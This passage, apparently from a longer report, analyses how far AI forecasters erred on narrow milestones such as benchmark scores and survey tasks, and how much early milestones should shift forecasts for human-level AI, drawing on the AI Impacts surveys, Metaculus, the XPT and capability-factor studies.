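ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the task forecasts moved earlier by only one year on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The journal version of the study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), compares 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and finds that 15 still had later forecast dates than in 2016. If the 2022 respondents were too pessimistic about language tasks, the 2023 respondents corrected only part of the error.

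### Questions with a fixed date

The AI Impacts lists are hard to grade partly because every task has its own deadline. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by using fixed-date questions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions of this general kind from Metaculus and offered prizes for good forecasts. By June 2023, Metaculus had settled 69 of them unambiguously, and Javier Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the forecasts on those 69 for bias.

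He found the percentile at which the true value fell in each forecast. For unbiased forecasts, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they bunch near the top, AI has progressed faster than people expected.

Across all 69 questions, the spread was consistent with no bias, but the errors differed in direction by topic. Forecasters had underestimated test scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but that could easily be due to chance. Chance does not explain the gap between test scores and the other topics well, except perhaps for economics.

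When forecasters expected too much, they often missed by a wide margin, with the true value more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The forecasts were also weak overall, only narrowly beating a strategy of treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate on questions due in about two years than on those due in under one. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or soon after, and he warned that nobody had thoroughly checked his results.

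An earlier study of Metaculus found its forecasts somewhat optimistic about AI progress. In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, looked at 41 questions that asked whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The median forecasts implied about 17 developments, and 11 happened. If the forecasts were accurate and the questions independent, a total that low would occur only about 2.5% of the time, but progress on one question often goes with progress on others, which makes a low total more likely. On questions about quantities, eight results showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower.

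Dillon's study also includes a small example of how open-ended dates can mislead. Of 41 questions about when something would happen, seven had settled, six of them early. These seven alone are not strong evidence of pessimism, because they leave out events that were overdue. Forecasters had given five events at least a 75% chance of having happened by then, and only two had.

Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest produced some of the clearest underestimates of AI progress. By June 2022, models had gained about seven times as many percentage points on MATH as the superforecasters predicted, and nearly twice as many on MMLU. Censoring does not explain these errors, because the questions had a fixed date.

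Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year were fairly close on both tests, with one too high and the other too low. They show that the bias need not last, though two results from one forecaster are too few to establish that it had gone. He had just seen how quickly scores could rise and no longer expected them to rise at the old pace.

Other forecasters have continued to underestimate AI's test scores. Soon after the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. Experts had also underestimated test scores in the institute's earlier work. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the 2025 AI Digest survey add more narrow forecasts, but they are mainly useful because the same people also gave dates for general AI.

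Narrow forecasts have missed in both directions and do not lean towards pessimism overall. Forecasts of test scores have tended to be too pessimistic since about 2021, as have the 2022 survey's forecasts about language. Forecasts about robots, games, computing power and the number of research papers have often been too optimistic. Someone who says that narrow forecasts offset the old general ones is choosing the topics where forecasts were too pessimistic, and those topics happen to be easy to score.

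Comparing narrow forecasts with general ones from the same period would help separate the effect of when a forecast was made from the effect of what it was about. But only one of the four groups (old narrow, old general, recent narrow and recent general) contains forecasts that proved too pessimistic, and general forecasts cannot prove too pessimistic until general AI exists.

| Forecasts | Optimistic misses | Pessimistic misses | Ungraded or ungradable |
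|---|---|---|---|
| Old, narrow | Simon on chess; early hopes for machine translation | None among the dated forecasts described here | Simon on music, theorems and psychology, because of vague wording |
| Old, general | Simon, Minsky and Good; 59% of the 1972 survey | None possible yet | The 42% in 1972 who said more than 50 years |
| Recent, narrow | Angry Birds and laundry in the 2016 survey; computing power and research papers on Metaculus | Language tasks in the 2022 survey; MMLU and MATH for 2022; LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026 | Most undone tasks from the 2022 survey; longer-range tasks from 2023 |
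| Recent, general | Musk's forecasts for 2025 | None possible yet | The AI Impacts medians for HLMI |

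## When an early milestone is evidence that general AI is nearer

Suppose AI learns to do a task in half the time forecasters expected. This is a reason to move up a forecast for general AI only if two conditions hold. First, the forecast must predate the early success, because a forecaster who already knew about it has presumably allowed for it. Second, whatever caused the early success must also affect when general AI arrives.

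The respondents behind the latest AI Impacts median answered in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's early success is no reason to move their date. A milestone that comes surprisingly early in 2026 might be a reason to move it, because they answered before it happened.

It is harder to tell why a milestone came early. If companies spent more on training than forecasters expected, AI should master almost every task that it learns from data earlier than forecast. If engineers tuned a model to one test, very little else should happen earlier as a result. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, some respondents expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, partly because many labs optimise their models for it. Sometimes a task turns out to be easier than it sounded, and then the early result is mostly evidence about that task.

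### How far one surprise moves a date

An invented example shows how much depends on why a milestone arrives early. A forecaster puts a milestone 10 years away and general AI 40 years away. For each, the natural logarithm of the actual wait divided by the forecast wait is normally distributed around zero, so she has no bias in either direction. The standard deviation is 0.7 for the milestone and 1.0 for general AI. About two thirds of such milestones therefore arrive within a factor of two of the forecast wait, and general AI has the same chance of arriving within a factor of 2.7.

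The milestone then arrives after five years. Its ratio is 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, about one standard deviation below the centre. The effect on general AI depends on the correlation between the two errors, written ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together:

new median = 40 × e^(ρ × (1.0 ÷ 0.7) × ln 0.5)

| Correlation between the errors | New median wait for general AI |
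|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years |
| 0.1 | 36 years |
| 0.3 | 30 years |
| 0.6 | 22 years |
| 1 | 15 years |

All these waits are measured from the original forecast, so a median of 22 years leaves 17 after the first five. Allowing for the fact that general AI did not arrive in those five years would add at most about a year. The same surprise can therefore justify moving the date by four years or by 18, and we can't tell from the milestone alone which is right.

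The forecaster is still very uncertain after the surprise. Her 80% interval for general AI ran from 11 to 144 years before it, and with a correlation of 0.6 it now runs from 8 to 62 years.

A single surprise of this size cannot cancel a fourfold discount based on the old failed forecasts. A reader who applies that discount starts with a wait of 160 years, and even a correlation of 1 shortens it only to about 59. A ratio of 0.025, like the one for a survey question that ChatGPT settled, would cancel the discount with a correlation of only about 0.26. But a ratio that low is more than five standard deviations from the centre, so it is mostly evidence that a spread of 0.7 was far too small for that task.

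### Why ten surprises may count as one

If ten milestones all arrive in half the forecast time, it is tempting to treat them as ten times the evidence. That is correct only if their errors are unrelated. When every pair of milestones has errors with correlation c, n milestones are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. In the next table, each milestone's error has a correlation of only 0.1 with the error for general AI.

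| Milestones that took half as long as forecast | Worth this many independent ones | New median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 36 years |
| Ten with unrelated errors | 10 | 15 years |
| Ten with c = 0.5 | 1.8 | 33 years |
| Ten with c = 0.9 | 1.1 | 36 years |

The five survey milestones that ChatGPT met closely resemble the case in the last row. If a reader already knows that a much better language model came out in late 2022, learning that it could also write a history essay adds little evidence about when general AI will arrive.

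If each milestone is strongly linked to general AI, the milestones cannot be independent of each other. Ten errors that each have a correlation of 0.6 with the same thing must have an average correlation with each other of at least 0.29. If c is 0.9, observing ten such milestones instead of one lowers the median only from 22 years to 21.

If one improvement makes ten very different tasks possible earlier than expected, it probably affects many others too, which is a reason to assume a higher correlation between those milestones and general AI. Ten early successes across law, plumbing, chemistry and childcare would be much stronger evidence of such a broad improvement than ten early scores on similar mathematics tests.

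### When the slowest task decides

HLMI covers every task, so it arrives only when machines can do the last one. A second invented example shows how this limits the value of early milestones. General AI consists of ten tasks. Nine have a median wait of 10 years and one has a median of 40. The waits are independent and follow exponential distributions, meaning that an unfinished task has the same chance of being finished in any year. The probability that AI can do all ten by year t is

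(1 − 2^(−t/10))^9 × (1 − 2^(−t/40))

The probability that all ten tasks are finished reaches 50% at about 55 years. This is longer than the hard task's 40-year median because any of the nine easier tasks may also prove slow. The median wait for those nine alone would be about 38 years.

| Change to the forecasts | Median wait for all ten tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 55 years |
| Halve the medians of the nine easier tasks | 42 years |
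| Let AI do the nine easier tasks at once | 40 years |
| Halve only the median of the hard task | 44 years |
| Halve all ten medians | 27 years |

Halving the wait for the hard task alone helps almost as much as halving the waits for the other nine. Once the easier tasks are solved quickly, further progress on them barely matters. If AI has done all nine by year five, the hard task still has a median of 40 years left, because under an exponential distribution the remaining wait doesn't depend on how much time has already passed. The median total is then 45 years.

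Early milestones would be much better evidence in the case shown in the last row of the table. If the cause that sped up the nine easier tasks also speeds up the hard one, the whole wait halves. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether progress on the tasks AI has learned carries over to the one holding it back. AI has not yet done that task, so it cannot be among the milestones that arrived early.

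The result also depends on requiring general AI to do every task. If it had to do only nine of the ten, the median would be about 31 years, and halving the waits for the nine easier tasks would cut it to about 17. Early milestones are therefore better evidence about when AI will be able to do most jobs than about when HLMI will arrive.

Neither example is an estimate of when general AI will arrive. Real tasks overlap, and nobody knows how many there are or how long the slowest will take.

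### Chess and other proxy tasks

Many early AI researchers thought that chess was a proxy task for general intelligence. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote that these researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. Researchers could isolate the principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, on this view, and then apply them to other problems. In the terms of the first example, the researchers took the correlation to be close to 1. Simon, who predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, told the same audience that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

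Douglas Hofstadter tied chess even more closely to general intelligence in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored of chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess, and HLMI has still not arrived 29 years later.

The mistake was to assume that abilities that go together in people must go together in machines. A human grandmaster can also hold a conversation and cross a busy road, but so can almost everyone else. Feigenbaum and McCorduck pointed to evidence against a link between chess skill and general intelligence even among people, since some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.

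Commercial success can mislead forecasters too. In the 1980s, an expert system called R1 configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. According to a 1984 magazine article that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical because computers were cheaper. If they were right, R1's success was evidence that computing had become cheaper. Cheaper computing would bring general AI closer only if the price of computing was what held it back, and Minsky and Schank thought general AI also needed new ideas.

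Researchers later called a task "AI-complete" if they thought a machine would need general intelligence to do it. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science, where a fast method for solving any one problem would give a fast method for all of them. In his 1987 doctoral thesis, Erik Mueller likewise claimed that solving any one AI problem would solve all the others. If a task really were AI-complete, a machine that could do it would have everything needed for general AI, so achieving it early would be more than evidence that general AI was near.

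But the analogy fails because nobody can prove that a task is AI-complete. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete because they can define it exactly, whereas nobody has an exact definition of understanding language or coping with unexpected events. Calling a task AI-complete is therefore a belief that people can test only when a machine does the task. Machine translation was once a common example, but language models now translate and HLMI has not arrived. If they manage only a restricted version of translation, as a defender of the label could reply, then success on that version is not the decisive sign of HLMI that an AI-complete task is supposed to provide.

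Translation was still a better proxy than chess, because the models that translate also write, summarise and program. Claude Shannon suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might both need a new type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together and no single part has a simple job. That is a fair description of neural networks, which did bring rapid progress on both. An early success in translation should therefore have moved forecasts for image recognition more than an early success in chess did. The record of proxy tasks is a reason to assume a low correlation when a machine can do only one thing, and a higher one when it acquires many abilities by the same method.

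### Do AI's abilities rise together?

Psychologists have long studied a similar question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. Researchers have since applied his methods to language models' test scores. They look for the single weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If that combination accounts for nearly all the variation, a model's result on one test is a good guide to its results on the rest.

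*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that scores on different tasks mostly rose together, with an average correlation of 0.56. Describing the pattern still took three factors, which were roughly reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor in a much larger sample. More recently, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found one dominant dimension.

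| Analysis | Models and tests | Share of variation on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores, tests from 2023 onwards | About half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |

For comparison, Ilić and Gignac put the usual share for people at 40 to 50%. The figures for models are not strictly comparable with each other because the teams used different tests and somewhat different methods. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes their disagreement over the number of factors mainly to changes in the models tested and to test sets that cover too few kinds of task.

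These results weaken the comparison with chess, but the percentages are not estimates of ρ. They describe how scores vary across models, while ρ describes how forecast errors vary together. The two can differ greatly because everyone expects newer models to beat older ones on most tests, so a forecaster can predict the general rise correctly and still make unrelated errors about particular tests.

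Part of the strong general factor comes from that expected rise. Epoch AI found a median correlation of about 0.7 between model rankings on different tests, but warned that samples covering many years raise such correlations. A model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line through time for each test and keeping only how far each model scored above or below it. This reduced the share of variation explained by the main dimension from 90% to 77%, but the average correlation between tests was still 0.71.

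That 0.71 is the most useful of these numbers for judging an early milestone, because it concerns models that did better than their release dates would suggest. It probably still overstates the link, since a milestone depends only on the best model available, while Krakauer's sample also includes weaker models from the same period, which trail on most tests.

Forecasters' actual errors look less closely linked. Epoch AI analysed a survey whose respondents predicted the best scores on five tests at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes results on these tests as quite correlated.

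| Test | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

The median respondent's forecast was clearly too low on two tests, about right on two and too high on one. Five results from one year are too few to show how strongly forecast errors are correlated, but they show that forecasts can be too low for some abilities and too high for others even when those abilities improve together.

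### Why the scores rise together

A general factor could arise in more than one way. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Test scores would look much the same in both. (Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman in 1916, arguing that overlap between what tests sample could produce the correlations without a single general ability.)

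The difference affects when we should expect general AI. In the deep world, an early success in mathematics suggests that the shared ability is ahead of schedule, so forecasts for untested tasks should move earlier too. In the contingent world, it may only mean that a company spent more on mathematics. Progress would continue in many areas as long as funding did, but companies would have to pay for each improvement separately, including for work that no test yet covers.

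After removing the main dimension, Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. The next largest pattern, which was only borderline significant, separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were relatively good at tasks that require a series of actions on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches what Anthropic was known to prioritise, and that focus did not make its models equally strong in mathematics.

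Krakauer also found that, after removing the general factor, scores on two difficult tests of mathematics and science tended to be positively related, as did scores on two tests of school arithmetic and short programs, while most other pairs were negatively related. The negative relations are weaker evidence of specialisation than they appear. Subtracting a nearly equally weighted average of five scores leaves remainders that sum to almost zero, so their average correlation should be close to −0.25 whatever the tests measure, and Krakauer reports −0.24.

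His claim that the general factor is breaking up is based on very few models. On four tests, the main dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. By then, leading models were also nearing the maximum score on some older tests, which left little variation to correlate. If later data confirm the decline, a surprising score on one test will be less useful for predicting scores on the others.

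### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of a common factor into a single scale. Individual tests become useless for tracking progress once models score near 100%, so Epoch AI links old tests to new ones through the models that have taken both. Epoch AI combined 41 tests in this way. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability:

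expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

The evidence for a common factor is how well the formula fits, not the existence of the index, because the formula describes each model with one number whether or not one is enough. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the tests it examined, although some agreement is inevitable because the index is calculated from those tests. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index is a poor guide to performance on some of them.

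The index also contains a clear example of a shared cause. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Someone who failed to foresee reasoning models would have been too pessimistic about many tests at once. This is evidence that surprises on different tests are highly correlated, but it also means that many of the early milestones since 2024 should count as one surprise.

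The index can show that a surprise was broad, but not how many years sooner to expect general AI. It compares language models with each other, and no point on it marks human-level ability at every task. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Epoch AI itself warns that a steady rise in the index need not mean a steady rise in anything else people care about.

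If AI began to automate AI research, that milestone would matter more than its place on the index suggests, because it could shorten the waits for other tasks rather than just being evidence that they were shorter than forecast. The method's developers think it could help detect such an acceleration.

### Abilities that lag behind

The common-factor studies mostly used tests that language models can take as text. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their general factor "artificial general intelligence" partly for this reason. They expected true general intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

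Haznitrama and colleagues tested this gap by adapting three psychological tests for ten models, most of them from 2025, and giving each test in text and in pictures. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to search the same box twice. People scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easier picture version without a record of their moves, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a full record, and its scores varied widely across three identical runs. GPT-5's score on the box test rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information.

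The models' combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard tests, as a common factor would predict. But for pattern-completion picture puzzles, the correlation was only 0.09. If a similar figure applied to forecast errors, early success on standard tests would barely change a forecast for the puzzles. With at most ten models, however, the true correlation could easily be negative or above 0.6. The leading models of late 2026 may also have closed some of the gap in scores.

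Other evidence from 2026 shows gaps within the areas where AI is strongest. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time, VentureBeat reports. The AI Index calls this pattern the "jagged frontier", a phrase from the writer Ethan Mollick. In software, the best model had reached 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but that test consists of small repairs. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a best score of 56% when Epoch AI asked models to rebuild whole programs from scratch, working alone, sometimes for weeks.

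Some gaps close once developers work on them. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares results in each field with the general index. Earlier Claude models lagged noticeably in mathematics, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level. This supports the expectation that AI will become more even across fields, but it fits both the contingent world and the deep one, because Anthropic may just have put more work into mathematics.

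Uneven ability lowers the correlation between early milestones and HLMI more than it lowers their correlation with less demanding forms of general AI, since a model that is excellent at programming but poor at reading a clock may still take over a large share of office work. The common-factor studies also leave out physical work.

Nobody has measured the correlation between an early milestone and the date of HLMI, so any value is a judgement. When a general language model reaches a milestone early, a correlation of 0.6 with the date of AI that can do most work at a computer seems defensible. For HLMI, 0.1 to 0.3 seems more reasonable until progress in language clearly carries over to robots and vision. With a correlation in that range and the spreads from the first example, one new milestone that took half as long as forecast would move the latest AI Impacts median from 2042 to between 2037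 and 2040. A correlation of 0.6 would move it to about 2034.

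## What people who made both kinds of forecast show

The best place to look for a link between errors about tasks and errors about general AI is among people who forecast both. Nobody can yet grade their dates for general AI, but researchers can check whether those who expect slow progress on tasks also give later dates for general AI, and whether both kinds of forecast change when news arrives.

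### Slow test forecasts and late general dates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

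| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But better language models led to all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. That surprise was mild for the experts, since events with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time.

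Participants also gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts 9%. The superforecasters, who were more pessimistic about the tests, were also more doubtful about early AGI.

A reader could use the test results to decide how much to trust each group. Someone who began by trusting both equally would give AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030. Treating the four results as independent evidence would shift almost all the trust to the experts and raise that chance to 8.9%. Treating them as a single result that was typically surprising would raise it to 6.9%. Neither method can go above the experts' own 9%, because both only weight forecasts that people have already made. Both also assume that the group that forecasts test results better will forecast general AI better.

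The tournament's climate questions are a reason to doubt that assumption. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to enthusiasm for their own field. The climate errors also show that neither group was too cautious about technology in general.

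Similarly, in the AI Digest survey for 2025, which Epoch AI analysed, respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than those who expected it later. The two beliefs don't have to go together, since Erdil expected fast progress on tests but a late date for HLMI.

### Does accuracy favour a particular date?

In the XPT, the people who did best on short-term questions held no distinctive views about the long term. The correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term risk estimates to trust.

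This result is only indirectly about when general AI will arrive, because someone can expect AGI in 2035 and still think it safe. The accuracy scores also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so a participant who did well on the AI questions could lose that advantage by misjudging something else, such as the price of hydrogen. Sarma and colleagues say that using short-term track records to improve long-range forecasts is an open problem.

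The AI Digest survey is more relevant because its questions were about AI and included one on when HLMI would arrive. Comparing each measure's actual rise with the rise the median respondent expected gives a sense of the errors.

| Measure | Value given to respondents | Forecast rise | Actual rise | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 33 points | 26 points | 0.8 |
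| Cybench | 35% | 27 points | 47 points | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 36 points | 48 points | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 38 points | 39 points | 1.0 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $11.3 billion | $25.7 billion | 2.3 |

Some of the starting values were out of date. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. Measured from that score, the actual rise was little more than half the forecast rise. The starting revenue figure used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The makers of OSWorld also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

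Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between a third and two fifths of them did. Across the five tests, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the true value, so respondents judged their uncertainty almost perfectly. Only 58% of the revenue intervals did, so respondents were too confident about how much customers would pay for AI. Revenue is probably closer than any single test to the effects general AI would have.

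Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did only slightly better on the test questions than those who gave earlier dates, averaging +0.059 against −0.014 (higher scores are better). The gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

The survey therefore does not show that people with early HLMI dates are misled by hype about next year's models, or that they have a better forecasting record than people with later dates. It also did not compare early dates with very late ones, because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. Hardly anyone shared the view of the typical 2016 researcher, who thought HLMI was 45 years away. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, and most of those with experience in AI had five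 years or less.

One year is also a short test. Someone who expects progress to continue until HLMI arrives in 2029 and someone who expects it to stall in 2028 can give identical forecasts for 2025, because they disagree about later years.

The survey also recorded how people reacted to an early milestone. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% within about a month of the test's release. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was around 10% above. People revised their forecasts in the right direction but slightly too far, even though the forecasts were for the same test, only a year ahead.

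### Parts dated later than the whole

In the first AI Impacts survey, HLMI did not come last, as it would have if researchers had worked out its date from the dates of the tasks it includes. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers of respondents who gave the number of years until an even chance of each milestone.

| What machines can do | Median wait from 2016 |
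|---|---|
| The job of a retail salesperson | 13.5 years |
| The job of a surgeon | 30 years |
| Every task (HLMI) | 40 years |
| The job of an AI researcher | 50 years |
| All occupations | 90 years |

Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do an AI researcher's job, so the milestone in the third row cannot come before the one in the fourth. The same survey forecast that machines would prove publishable mathematical theorems by 2066, five years after its headline date for HLMI. Each respondent may have been consistent, because AI Impacts asked different random groups different questions. But random groups from one population should give roughly compatible answers if that population has a settled view.

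The table also shows why some writers give the 2016 survey's date for HLMI as 2056 and others as 2061. The 2056 date, or 2057 in AI Impacts' own summary, comes from the median of 40 years given by the half of respondents who named years. The other half gave probabilities for set dates, and their median probability of HLMI within 40 years was just 30%. Grace and colleagues' 2061 date combines both halves, as the later AI Impacts medians do, so it is the right figure to compare with those medians.

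The wording about occupations made a much larger difference than the method of averaging. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, later updated) reports 2016 medians ranging from 2056 to at least 2106, depending on how the question was worded. When asked about 20 years ahead, people gave a median chance of 10% to HLMI and 0.01% to the automation of all occupations.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap in their 2023 survey, but they suggest that thinking through particular jobs may have made the automation of all occupations seem further away. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. If so, this matters for early milestones, because people who consider the parts of general AI one by one would give later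 dates than people who consider it all at once. There are other possible explanations. For instance, respondents may have had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks.

In the latest survey, the wait was 18 years for HLMI and 74 years for all occupations, about 4.1 times as long. That gap is as large as the correction critics want to make. Applying the fourfold discount from Good's failed guess moves the HLMI forecast to 2096, and the respondents who considered occupations said 2098 without any discount. A reader therefore has to choose which forecast to correct before arguing over whether early milestones offset the failed forecasts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the questions and reporting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

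### Task dates and general dates moved separately

| Answers collected | HLMI | Wait | All occupations | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 122 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 93 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 74 years |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059. Grace and colleagues later recalculated it after small changes to the code and data cleaning.)

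Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later and the date for the typical task moved three years later. ChatGPT was released before the next round, in which the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, the date for all occupations 48 years earlier, and the date for the typical task one year earlier. From 2016 to 2023, the HLMI date moved 14 years earlier overall, even though the dates for most of the tasks compared in the journal version of the study moved later.

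Measuring the shifts in calendar years exaggerates the contrast, because a task five years away cannot move 13 years earlier. Counting from 2022, a one-year shift shortens a five-year wait by a fifth, and the 13-year shift shortened the wait for HLMI by about a third. The forecast for HLMI still moved more, by nearly twice as much on a logarithmic scale.

*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents to a 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. But when the researchers resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, that group's date for human-level AI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The panel was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. Still, repeat forecasts from the same people are rare, and these give no sign that expecting milestones sooner led people to expect human-level AI sooner.

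Alexander noticed that forecasters give much the same number of years whenever they are surveyed, which partly explains why the task dates have drifted later. (The writer Charles Platt similarly observed that forecasters always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away.) Someone who always gives the same number of years moves the date one year later for every year that passes. The task dates slipped by about half that much from 2016 to 2022. The HLMI date has not slipped at all, and since 2022 it has moved much earlier.

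The year by which HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving was 2025 in the first survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 10% date moved later overall while the middle date moved earlier, and it is hard to describe both shifts as a single bias that a reader could correct.

In these series, most of the offset has already happened. Measured from 2022, the wait for HLMI fell by nearly half in two rounds, from 38 years to 20. The surveys cannot show how much of that was due to ChatGPT, because the respondents were mostly different people each time and AI Impacts had widened its sample from two publication venues to six (though Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference). But halving the remaining wait because of the surprises of 2022 would probably count those surprises twice.

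The case for adjusting the latest median to account for who is missing from it is stronger. Of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts invited, 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on. This doesn't show whether those people would give earlier or more accurate dates.

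### News that moved general dates

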